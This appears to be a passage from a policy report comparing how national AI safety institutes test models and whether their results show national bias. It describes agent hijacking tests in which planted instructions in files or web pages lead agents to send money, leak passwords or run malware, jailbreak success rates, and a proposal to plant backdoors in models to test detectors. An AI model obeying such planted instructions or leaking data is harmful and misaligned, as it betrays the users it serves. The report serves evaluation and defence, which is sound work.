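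The UK led a second part of the exercise, on hacking (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). British testers ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, ten times in English and ten times in Korean, for 800 runs in all. They also ran it ten times on each of 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark. Everyone used UK AISI's Inspect platform and agreed on the prompting beforehand. This avoided much of the debugging that the pilot had required, but it raised the risk of correlated errors. The American institute still took part in the analysis.

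### Agents and automated judges

The Network published its next results at a meeting in Vancouver on 17 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), followed in January 2026. It lists every member of the ten-member Network except the United States, although the testers used a version of Cybench that US CAISI had prepared. The United States had not left the Network, since CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025 (CAISI, 2026).

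This exercise tested agents equipped with simulated tools, such as email or a bank account. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something criminal, such as a false identity. In others, the user was innocent, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to send money or data to a stranger. The remaining tasks were harmless requests that an agent could mishandle, for example by posting a password along with a batch of tweets.

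Model A, a large closed model, passed about 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed about 23%. Two other models, C and D, acted as judges. UK AISI's public summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that Model C disagreed with human raters about 23% of the time on average, and Model D about 28%. The rates varied by language, from 15% to 36% for Model C and from 23% to 41% for Model D. Both judges were usually more lenient than the human raters, but stricter in Mandarin.

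An institute that uses an automated judge to save money can therefore get quite different results depending on which judge it chooses. That choice could also introduce national bias if judges favour models from their own developer. For this reason, Vij and colleagues had picked a judge from outside the tested models' families. A relying state should be wary of a ranking of American and Chinese models in which an American model did all the marking, unless human raters have checked a sample from each country.

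Human raters did not always agree either. Singapore rated the English results, and Australia, Japan and Korea checked its ratings. The Australian and French institutes report the same English pass rates for Model A wherever both give them, which suggests that they used a shared set of ratings. Japan's figures come from its own staff. Japan warned that the letters it used to label the models might not match everyone else's, but the numbers are so close that the letters almost certainly match.

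| English tasks | Tasks | Model A, shared | Model A, Japan | Model B, shared | Model B, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal request, fraud | 64 | 56% | 58% | 44% | 44% |
| Criminal request, leak | 29 | 34% | 31% | 10% | 10% |
| Planted instruction, fraud | 13 | 31% | 31% | 23% | 15% |
| Planted instruction, leak | 25 | 84% | 84% | 4% | 4% |
| Harmless request, leak | 25 | 72% | 68% | 12% | 28% |
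| All tasks | 156 | 57% | 56% | 24% | 26% |

The totals differ by no more than two points, which is reassuring. But on harmless requests, Model B passed seven of 25 tasks according to Japan's raters and three according to the shared ratings. The Australian institute said Model B failed many of these tasks because it stopped midway or couldn't operate a tool, and raters may well differ on whether an agent that breaks down has behaved safely. A relying state that bought a model for routine office work would care most about these tasks, on which the raters agreed least.

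The exercise also covered dangers that a single foreign evaluator would probably have missed. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, including one in which the agent poses as the mobile operator Safaricom and sends a customer a link to "update" the PIN for M-Pesa, a mobile payment service. Both agents refused this task in English but carried it out in Telugu. However, agents often resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian raters suspected that the agents were just less able to follow instructions in Farsi. If so, the agents will become less safe as their Farsi improves.

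### Hacking tests and a reversed result

In the hacking part of the exercise, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F. The testers gave each model ten attempts at the 40 Cybench tasks and at 79 easier tasks from the InterCode benchmark, then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected the results more than any setting did. Model E solved about 68% of the InterCode tasks and 11% of the Cybench tasks, and Model F solved about 57% and 8%. An institute could truthfully describe either model as good or bad at hacking, depending on which benchmark it chose to report.

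Other choices had less effect than the testers expected. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and agents usually found a way around the loss of a single tool. Faults in the test environment may have mattered more. A search for error messages found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four failures in ten attempts. The faults were unintentional, but the same environment seems to have obstructed Model F about three times as often as Model E.

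UK AISI's public summary and the analysis in the full report differ on which model was more sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The summary states that Model F became less accurate as the temperature rose and that Model E was largely unaffected. In the analysis, Model E's average score on InterCode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while Model F's success rate barely changed. The full report's closing list of findings repeats the summary's version, but the data support the analysis. The testers suggested that Model F was less affected because they had limited it to the 64 most likely next tokens at each step and had set no such limit for Model E.

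This was presumably a drafting error, but it remained in a report that nine institutes signed, six months after the summary appeared. The code names probably helped it go uncorrected. Outsiders could not question a claim about "Model F", but many have used popular open-weight models and might have questioned a false claim about one of them if the report had named it.

### Korea and Singapore run the same tasks

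The exercise that South Korea and Singapore published in January 2026 shows most clearly how far two institutes' results can differ. According to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), the two institutes jointly designed 11 office and customer-service scenarios, then each ran them ten times on the same three models in its own test environment. They split each task into 5 to 15 factual conditions, such as whether the agent had disclosed a password in an email. A run counted as fully safe only if the agent met every safety condition that applied.

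| Share of runs | Singapore | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, fully safe | 57% | 35% |
| Model B, fully safe | 36% | 14% |
| Model C, fully safe | 14% | 3% |
| Model A, fully safe and correct | 39% | 8% |
| Model B, fully safe and correct | 14% | 3% |
| Model C, fully safe and correct | 2% | 0% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but their scores were far apart. Singapore AISI attributed the gap to differences in set-up and in the software around the agents. A ministry that required an agent to be fully safe in at least half of its runs would accept Model A on Singapore's results and reject it on Korea's. If this pattern is general, a relying state can trust a foreign institute's ranking of models more than any single score, and would need to know whose test a threshold will apply to before setting it.

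The detailed conditions seem to have helped with scoring. When people checked a tenth of the runs, they disagreed with the automated judge on 18% of safety verdicts at both institutes, but on only 6% or 7% of correctness verdicts. Factual questions, such as whether a password appeared in an email, also leave less room for bias than questions about whether an agent behaved responsibly.

### Why these results do not settle the question of bias

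The exercises show that joint testing catches accidental errors, and an institute that exchanges logs with two others also can't easily hide a bug that works in its favor. The exercises offer much less evidence on national bias, partly because the members avoided the conditions in which it would show. They prioritized method over results, hid the models' identities in the published scores of every exercise after the pilot, and never had institutes from two rival states test each other's leading models.

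The members had good reasons to keep the models anonymous. A company is less likely to object to a low score that nobody can connect with it, and institutes can discuss their mistakes more freely when no product's reputation is at stake. But anonymity puts states that rely on these evaluations at a disadvantage. A government choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 would like to know which one scored 85.1% and which 73.7%. The participants know because they saw the names on their scoring sheets, while a government outside the Network has only the averages. Membership therefore gives some protection against having results withheld.

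The American and British institutes took the opposite approach in their joint pre-release test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their November 2024 report named the model and described what it could do in biology, hacking and software development. It also reported that testers could routinely get round the safeguards they tried. The American institute thus put its name to a poor result for an American developer, Anthropic, at least when working with its British counterpart.

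That is some evidence against withholding, but it reveals little about home bias. The two institutes mostly ran different tasks, so their scores can't be compared directly. Every model they used for comparison was also American, so the report would not have shown whether both institutes were lenient towards American models in general. The institutes also depended on Anthropic's cooperation, which a state outside the arrangement could not count on.

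### A design that would measure home bias

Two institutes and two models are enough for a basic test. Suppose evaluator A comes from the same state as model a, and evaluator B from the same state as model b. Each evaluator scores both models on the same kind of task, with these results:

| | Model a | Model b |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 70 | 60 |
| Evaluator B | 64 | 62 |

Both evaluators think model a is better, and it may well be. Evaluator A may also be more generous, or better at elicitation, with every model. The calculation has to remove both of these effects. Write Aa for the score that A gives to model a, and so on. The difference Aa − Ba contains A's general generosity relative to B's, plus any extra that A gives to its home model. The difference Ab − Bb contains the same general generosity, minus any extra that B gives to its own home model. Subtracting one from the other leaves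 the two extras added together, and half of that is the average home bias:

home bias = [(Aa − Ba) − (Ab − Bb)] / 2

In the example, A scores model a 6 points higher than B does and model b 2 points lower, so the average home bias is (6 − (−2))/2 = 4 points. In a test of dangerous capabilities, an institute protecting its home model would produce a negative number.

Small tests measure bias imprecisely. If each of the four tests has 100 independent items that a model either passes or fails, the standard error of the result, or its typical random error, is about 4.8 points, so an apparent bias of 4 points could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 2,300 items per test. Having an 80% chance of detecting a true bias of 4 points would take about 1,100 items per test. The 156 tasks that the Network used for each language in 2025 would give a standard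 error of nearly 4 points.

The institutes need fewer items if they both use the same ones, because an item that is hard for a model at one institute is usually hard for it at the other. If the correlation between the two institutes' results on each item is 0.8, the number of items needed falls from 2,300 to about 460. The institutes would have to keep the items secret from developers and agree on them before either had seen any scores.

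The formula gives only the average of the two biases. A third evaluator, C, from neither state, can separate them. If C scores model a at 66 and model b at 60, then A and B each favour their home model by 4 points. If C scores them at 64 and 62, A's bias is 8 points and B has none. These separate estimates are half as precise as the average, so matching its precision takes four times as many items. They also depend on C being neutral, which an ally of one side might not be.

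The existing exercises show that differences in method can also look like bias. Outsiders don't know which countries' models Korea and Singapore tested, but the two countries' scores for Models A and B can stand in for the four numbers in the formula. The apparent bias is then 0.2 points for fully safe runs and 10.3 points for runs that were both fully safe and correct. The second figure is larger because Korea's set-up was so hard that both models scored close to zero, which left little room for a gap between them. Comparing odds avoids most of this distortion. Model A's odds of a fully safe and correct run were 4.1 times Model B's in Singapore and 3.0 times in Korea. There were so few successes in Korea that chance could explain the difference.

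Rating alone has a smaller effect. Applying the formula to the Japanese and shared ratings of the same English runs gives an apparent bias of 1.3 points, although nationality probably had nothing to do with it. An apparent home bias of 1 or 2 points in a real test would therefore be weak evidence of national favour. A convincing study would use several models from each state, because with only one pair, researchers can't tell national favour from a test set-up that happens to suit one model.

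Even a solid result would not show whether the bias was deliberate or came from greater familiarity with domestic models. To separate the causes, each institute's raters could score a batch of transcripts with the models' names removed and a comparable batch with the names visible. Any extra favour shown when the names are visible would come from knowing the model's origin. Favour that remains when they are hidden must have another source, such as skill in running the tests. This would take few new resources, because the Network already has thousands of transcripts and raters in nine countries or blocs.

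### How other fields compare laboratories

National measurement institutes, which maintain each country's standards for units such as the kilogram, have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under a 1999 arrangement, they accept one another's calibrations, and they support that trust with regular comparisons. A pilot laboratory typically sends the same object to each participant in turn. The participants measure it and report a value with its uncertainty before they see anyone else's results. The published report names each institute and shows how far its value was from an agreed reference value.

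Under their rules, if a result looks wrong, the pilot laboratory asks the institute to check for numerical errors but doesn't reveal the size or direction of the discrepancy. In the AI institutes' 2024 pilot, by contrast, Singapore debugged its code together with two teams whose scores it could see, and its score then moved to within a quarter of a point of the American one. That was a sensible way to learn, and the explanation for the change is convincing. If it became routine, however, it would encourage institutes to look for errors only until their scores agreed, which would hide real differences along with accidental ones.

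Laboratories often judge such results by the E<sub>n</sub> number, which is the laboratory's result minus the reference value, divided by their combined uncertainty at roughly 95% confidence. A value above 1 or below −1 calls for an explanation. If the reference is the average of the British and American GSM8K scores, and Singapore ran all 1,319 questions, Singapore's original score had an E<sub>n</sub> of about −3.1 and its corrected score about 0.5. The Network could publish this number for every member in every exercise without revealing any test questions.

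Chemical weapons inspections are closer to AI testing, because states have strong reasons to dispute the findings. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) designates laboratories in member states to analyse samples from its inspections. To stay designated, a laboratory must take regular proficiency tests, in which it has to identify the relevant chemicals in samples without being told what they contain. It fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there. At least two designated laboratories examine the real samples that inspectors send away for analysis, and the inspected state may keep a portion to test for itself.

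Splitting samples in this way lets other states check a finding by a government with an interest in the outcome. After Sergei and Yulia Skripal were poisoned in Salisbury in 2018, British authorities gave OPCW inspectors portions of their samples, and the inspectors also collected their own. The designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. They did not examine who was responsible, and Russia continued to deny that it was, but other governments no longer had to rely on Britain's word about which chemical was used.

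An open-weight model is easier to share among institutes than a chemical sample, because each institute can have an exact copy. With a closed model, the developer would have to guarantee that all the institutes were using the same version. An institute can also run a test and send a random tenth of the transcripts to another institute for scoring, which requires neither access to the model nor much computing power. A relying state with a few trained raters could do the scoring itself, although it would see only the runs that the first institute had recorded.

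Proficiency tests are harder to copy because nobody knows a commercial model's true level of danger. Organisers could instead train a model with a known flaw, such as a hidden backdoor, and send it to the institutes along with several clean models, all under code names. They would then learn which institutes find the flaw and which raise false alarms. Code names would also prevent an institute from looking for backdoors only in the models of its government's adversaries.

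## What different states' published evaluations of the same models show

The Network concealed which model got which score in its joint exercises, but several institutes have published evaluations that name the models. Where two states have tested the same model separately, readers can check whether the second report would have changed the conclusion of a state that relied on the first. Most of these evaluations concern Chinese open-weight models.

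### US CAISI's reports on Chinese models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed US CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and the centre released its first on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model tested, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

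The gap was wider on security. Testers tried agent hijacking, which uses planted instructions like those in the Network's third exercise. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents based on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

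US CAISI also disputed DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap, finding that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Its most contested finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American models did.

In December 2025, US CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. It described Kimi as "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, "in particular" in cyber and mathematical reasoning. But in the report's own scores, Kimi gained about 7 points on average in each of those two domains, and less than 2 points in software engineering and in science. The sentence may just be badly drafted, but a minister who read only the summary would wrongly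 conclude that Kimi had improved least in cyber and mathematical reasoning.

Kimi also beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on seven of the eight benchmarks, though the centre did not highlight this. A government that wants to run a model on its own servers can't download GPT-5, so this comparison matters more to it than the gap between Kimi and GPT-5.

The next report, in May 2026, covered DeepSeek V4 Pro. US CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks in five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. The estimate relies on item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

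1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

The centre fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each domain equal weight. It then rescaled the abilities so that every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds of solving a task. V4's closest American equivalent was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

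### The dispute over the DeepSeek report

Much of the criticism concerned how the US government presented the findings. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Every other government could make the same argument against relying on American AI. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a supporter who said the evaluation confirmed old warnings that Chinese models are easier to subvert. *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, an essay on Eric Hartford's website, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare and pointed out that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data.

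That is a fair objection to Lutnick's language, but it does little to weaken the tests. The hijacking and jailbreaking tests measure how easily outsiders can misuse a model, whatever its developer intended. An agent that obeys a planted instruction can leak a ministry's passwords even if it has no backdoor.

A more technical objection is that American and Chinese models may be tested with different safeguards. American companies run filters on their own servers that block some dangerous requests, while a downloaded model comes without them. US CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, explains that the centre ran its security and safeguard tests on American models with their usual filters and on Chinese models without any. This is how the Chinese models would operate if a user hosted them without adding protection. The centre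 warned that tests of Z.ai's own online service might give different results. The comparison therefore suits a hospital that downloads a model and adds no filters, but a ministry that installs its own filters or buys the model as a service would need another test.

Other testers broadly agree with US CAISI on this point. A separate evaluation, reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading American models in capability but far behind in safety.

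Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, also criticised the measure of CCP narratives. It complained that US CAISI had not specified which narratives it tested or how it decided what was accurate, and that benchmarks built with federal agencies made independent verification harder. The first complaint looks at least partly mistaken, since CAISI refers readers to a section of its full 2025 report for the details, but private benchmarks are harder to verify independently.

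The measure counts agreement with one government's talking points, so even with better documentation it couldn't detect a model that leans towards the US government's. US CAISI's mandate covers "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems, which gives it no reason to build a test for that. A state that relies on CAISI's evaluations and wants politically neutral models would have to find such a test elsewhere or write one.

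The problem also varies by language, which the four-to-one ratio doesn't show. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that V3.1 followed misleading CCP talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, against 2% to 3% for the American models. In English, V3.1 therefore did so about twice as often as its American rivals. Kimi's figures aren't comparable with DeepSeek's because the centre used a larger set of questions for Kimi. Kimi agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Spanish-speaking government could reasonably conclude from US CAISI's figures that this was a minor concern.

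Several other results ran against American commercial interests. V4 Pro was cheaper than the American reference model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, ahead of every American open-weight model. The centre tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded, although an automated system that tailored its attacks to the model succeeded sooner than it did against closed American models.

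US CAISI also took steps that helped Chinese models perform well. It used the settings their developers recommended and reproduced some of the developers' results to check that it had configured the models properly. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5% to 10% lower. It also committed to its benchmarks before testing V4, so it could not drop those on which V4 did well. An institute that wanted Chinese models to look weak could have skipped these steps without anyone noticing.

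The result of the cost comparison still depends heavily on the reference model. To find an American equivalent for V4 Pro, the centre excluded models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This is a sensible way to find the best American offer, but it excludes the models that would have made V4 Pro look cheapest by comparison.

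UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. At advertised prices, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. A state that had read only the American report would expect modest savings from V4, while one that also read the British report would see that some savings could be enormous. Both findings can be right, because the American comparison used GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model, and the British one used Opus 4.5, a large, expensive model.

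### Eight months against four to seven

The British figures come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), its first public estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models in hacking. It put V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the closed models. All the closed models it named were American, so its estimate looks more favourable to China than US CAISI's eight months. A reader might suspect the American institute of exaggerating its country's lead.

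UK AISI ran two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website, with five attempts at each. In the second, they attacked simulated computer networks. The best known of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Separating the results by model and test makes most of the disagreement disappear:

| Model | Institute | What it tested | American model at a similar level | Lag |
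|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | US CAISI | Five domains | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated networks | None; below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US CAISI | All domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
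| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The lower end of the British range, four months, is for GLM-5.2, which came out about two months after V4 Pro. US CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability and likewise matched it to Opus 4.6, a gap of four months. The agreement is more convincing because CAISI and UK AISI used different tasks, but their results are not fully independent, since the two institutes share testing software and work closely together.

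Differences between domains explain another part of the gap. US CAISI measured GLM-5.2's lag as six months overall and four months in hacking, so the choice of domain alone changed its estimate by two months. Similarly, V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, but scored 14 to 17 points lower on hacking, abstract reasoning and a private programming test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself chose, V4 was level with models released only two months earlier.

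The American evidence on V4's hacking alone is thin. US CAISI ran a single new benchmark and estimated V4's score of 32% from a subset of the tasks. The British evidence is also mixed, because on the networks V4 did not match even Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading hacking models when Anthropic released it seven months earlier. That result is about as unfavourable to V4 as the American estimate.

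Measuring lags in months also distorts the comparison somewhat, because a lag is the difference between two release dates and companies release models at irregular intervals. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about three months apart, so a small change in GLM-5.2's score can change its lag from four months to seven if no other model came out in between. Token limits differed too. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks, while US CAISI allowed one million on its main hacking benchmark and counted most input tokens at a small fraction of their actual number. UK AISI thought it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

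Random error is too small to account for the difference. US CAISI reported a margin of error of 28 points either way for V4's ability. American models gained about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 57 a month, so the margin equals only about half a month of progress. It doesn't cover the choice of benchmarks, which matters far more.

Either institute could still have a home bias, but the difference between eight months and four to seven months is not evidence of it, because the two institutes would probably get different numbers even if neither had a preference. Their work on GLM-5.2's hacking, where they agreed, is a better comparison.

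The British report would still have changed what a relying state did. A central bank that had read only the American report on V4 might have thought it had eight months before anyone could download a model that could hack as well as the best closed ones. The British report put the warning time at as little as four months. But US CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 gave the same figure, so the central bank would have gained as much from a newer American report as from the British one.

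Private testers reported still smaller gaps. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. These are largely defensive tasks, whereas UK AISI and US CAISI concentrated on attacks. A blog post, Intelligibberish's *Open Source AI Closes the Gap* (2026), reports that the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models about three months behind on its general index in the spring of 2026. This estimate predates GLM-5.2 and covers open-weight models from every country, so readers could use it to question whether eight months is typical, but not to correct the figure for any one model.

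### Three institutes and one hacking benchmark

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, provides the closest thing to a repeated measurement. It tests how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets the top score for a flaw, 16 points, by running code of its choice on the target.

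Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.2 and then its successor, GLM-5.3, on ExploitBench. The institute published the results on 30 October, and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 described them in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. Others had already reported that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at writing attacks.

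The Japanese testers found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. It may have written working attacks in those tasks without submitting them. The testers changed three settings for how their software handled the model's reasoning, including whether the software sent earlier reasoning back to the model at each step. GLM-5.3's average then rose to 8.34 points, almost 14 times the first result, and GLM-5.2's rose to 3.37.

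The table gives each result as a percentage of the maximum score.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| Japan, revised settings | 21.0% | 52.1% | Not rerun |
| US CAISI | 21.4% | About 61% | 38.1% |
| US CAISI and UK AISI jointly | 24% | Not tested | Not named |
| Z.ai | – | About 54% | – |

A state relying on Japan's first result would have treated GLM-5.3 as almost harmless. In the corrected result, GLM-5.3 was the most capable of the three models Japan compared, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the top level, running code of its choice, in seven tasks, while Opus 4.8 did so in one and GLM-5.2 in none. In an eighth task, GLM-5.3 gained control of the program's next instruction. These attacks worked against V8 on its own, without the browser's other defences.

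Japan published both a faulty score of 3.8% for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, and its diagnosis of the error. It had no obvious reason to make the model look weak, but if an American institute had published only the 3.8%, many readers would have taken it for national bias. Ordinary settings can put an unfamiliar foreign model at a severe disadvantage, and checking a second source is a very good way to expose this kind of error. US CAISI had put GLM-5.3 at about 61% in September, so anyone comparing the two scores would have known that something was wrong. The settings CAISI listed for GLM-5.2 in July also included preserving the model's reasoning, which closely resembles one of Japan's three changes. The Japanese testers could not establish which of the three mattered most.

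The difference that remains on GLM-5.3 after the correction arises because US CAISI gave the model three attempts at each task and counted the best, while Japan gave it one.

The scores for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 also allow a rough check for American bias. With Japan as the neutral third evaluator, the home-bias formula from the joint exercises suggests that US CAISI favoured Opus 4.8 by 5.1 points. With Japan's first settings for GLM-5.2, the apparent bias falls to 1.6 points. The estimate is weak evidence of national bias because it changes this much when a third country adjusts its software.

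US CAISI tested a version of Opus 4.8 without the developer's outer safeguards so that refusals would not lower its score. An institute normally needs the developer's help to do this, so better access to domestic models could also raise those models' scores even if the testers have no preference.

Private tests support the main finding on GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same techniques failed against Claude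 models with their safeguards in place.

A state relying on these evaluations can accept that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking, because American and Japanese institutes and an outside firm all found this. Because Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the state should be more cautious about the claim that Claude resisted every attack until a tester with no stake in Anthropic's sales reproduces the result.

### How many models several states have tested

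For at least three Chinese models, two or more states have each published results that name the model. The US, the UK and Japan have all done so for GLM-5.2, the US and the UK for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the US and Japan for GLM-5.3. The same is true of a few American models. Llama 3.1 405B was tested in the three-way pilot in 2024, and institutes used Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 for comparison. These are minimum counts, and any named results from Singapore, South Korea, the EU or China would add to them. The Korean and Singaporean exercise isn't counted because the two institutes identified its models only by letter.

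The British and Japanese reports cover only hacking, so they can't confirm or contradict US CAISI's findings on hijacking, political narratives or biology. The three institutes also belong to allied governments, which limits what their agreement can show about a shared bias.

The UK and the US both tested Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, but UK AISI and US CAISI (2026) published a single joint assessment on 23 July, so the model doesn't have two independent results. They found that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

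Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the two institutes did not name those American models. The models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, against 32.2% for Kimi K3. In a report US CAISI released six days earlier, the best named American model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, scored 57.2%. Either at least one of the unnamed models must have scored much higher than any model in that report, or the set-up must have changed. A government worried about attacks on its browsers would want to know which models these were. The institutes may have had to keep tests of new models confidential, but the effect was to name the weaker Chinese model and not the more dangerous American ones.

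### Results that hurt an institute's own side

The clearest example of an institute criticising a firm from its own country is still the 2024 joint American and British report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's weak safeguards. Since the American institute became US CAISI in June 2025, every assessment of a named model on NIST's list of the centre's publications has been of a Chinese one. After Congress began asking in August 2026 why the centre's reports had stopped, the next assessment on the list was of GLM-5.3, which is also Chinese.

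The AI Action Plan asked for evaluations of Chinese models, so this pattern follows from the centre's instructions and need not reflect bias among its staff. The reports use American models as the standard for judging Chinese ones. They have included favourable findings about Chinese models' prices and security, and they show, though not prominently, that American models perform best at hacking. Since 2025, however, they have not included an assessment designed to find an American model's weaknesses. A state that relied only on these reports would know much more about the faults of DeepSeek's models than about those of OpenAI's or Anthropic's, even if every figure was correct.

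The British and Japanese reports can't show how those institutes would treat a domestic firm, since neither included a British or Japanese model. UK AISI's need for early access may also give it reason to be careful with American developers. It showed no sign of this in its report on open-weight models, where it wrote that American models' lead in hacking had shrunk.

### Tests that nobody published

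A published record can't show how often institutes test a model and withhold the result. Suppose an institute tests ten domestic and ten foreign models and finds serious flaws in four of each. If it publishes all its results for the foreign models but only the good ones for the domestic models, readers will see serious flaws in 40% of the foreign models and none of the domestic ones. Another institute could repeat every published test and get the same results. An institute that had found no flaws in its domestic models would have the same published record.

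Some tests go unpublished. UK AISI's figure of six to ten months for most of 2025, for example, came from internal evaluations that it did not disclose until 2026. There is no indication that Britain withheld them for strategic reasons, and an institute may simply prefer to wait until it trusts a method. Whatever the reason, a government looking for a second opinion when US CAISI published its DeepSeek report in September 2025 could not have known that British testers had relevant results.

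Publication delays are easier to see when an institute dates its reports. US CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July 2026, and CAISI's release page shows that it was published on 17 July, nine days later. Announcing tests in advance reveals more, as UK AISI did in its report on open-weight models, saying it intended to run the same tests on Kimi K3 once Moonshot released the weights.

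## When access is withheld: the 2026 hold on British testing of American models

In September 2026, UK AISI could not test some of the most important new models because the White House had asked the two leading American developers not to hand them over yet. The hold was short, but it showed a weakness in relying on two evaluators when one government can decide what both can test.

### American controls before September

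UK AISI's early access to American models has always depended on the developers' goodwill, and formally so did the US government's. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the US government added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its testing partners and updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

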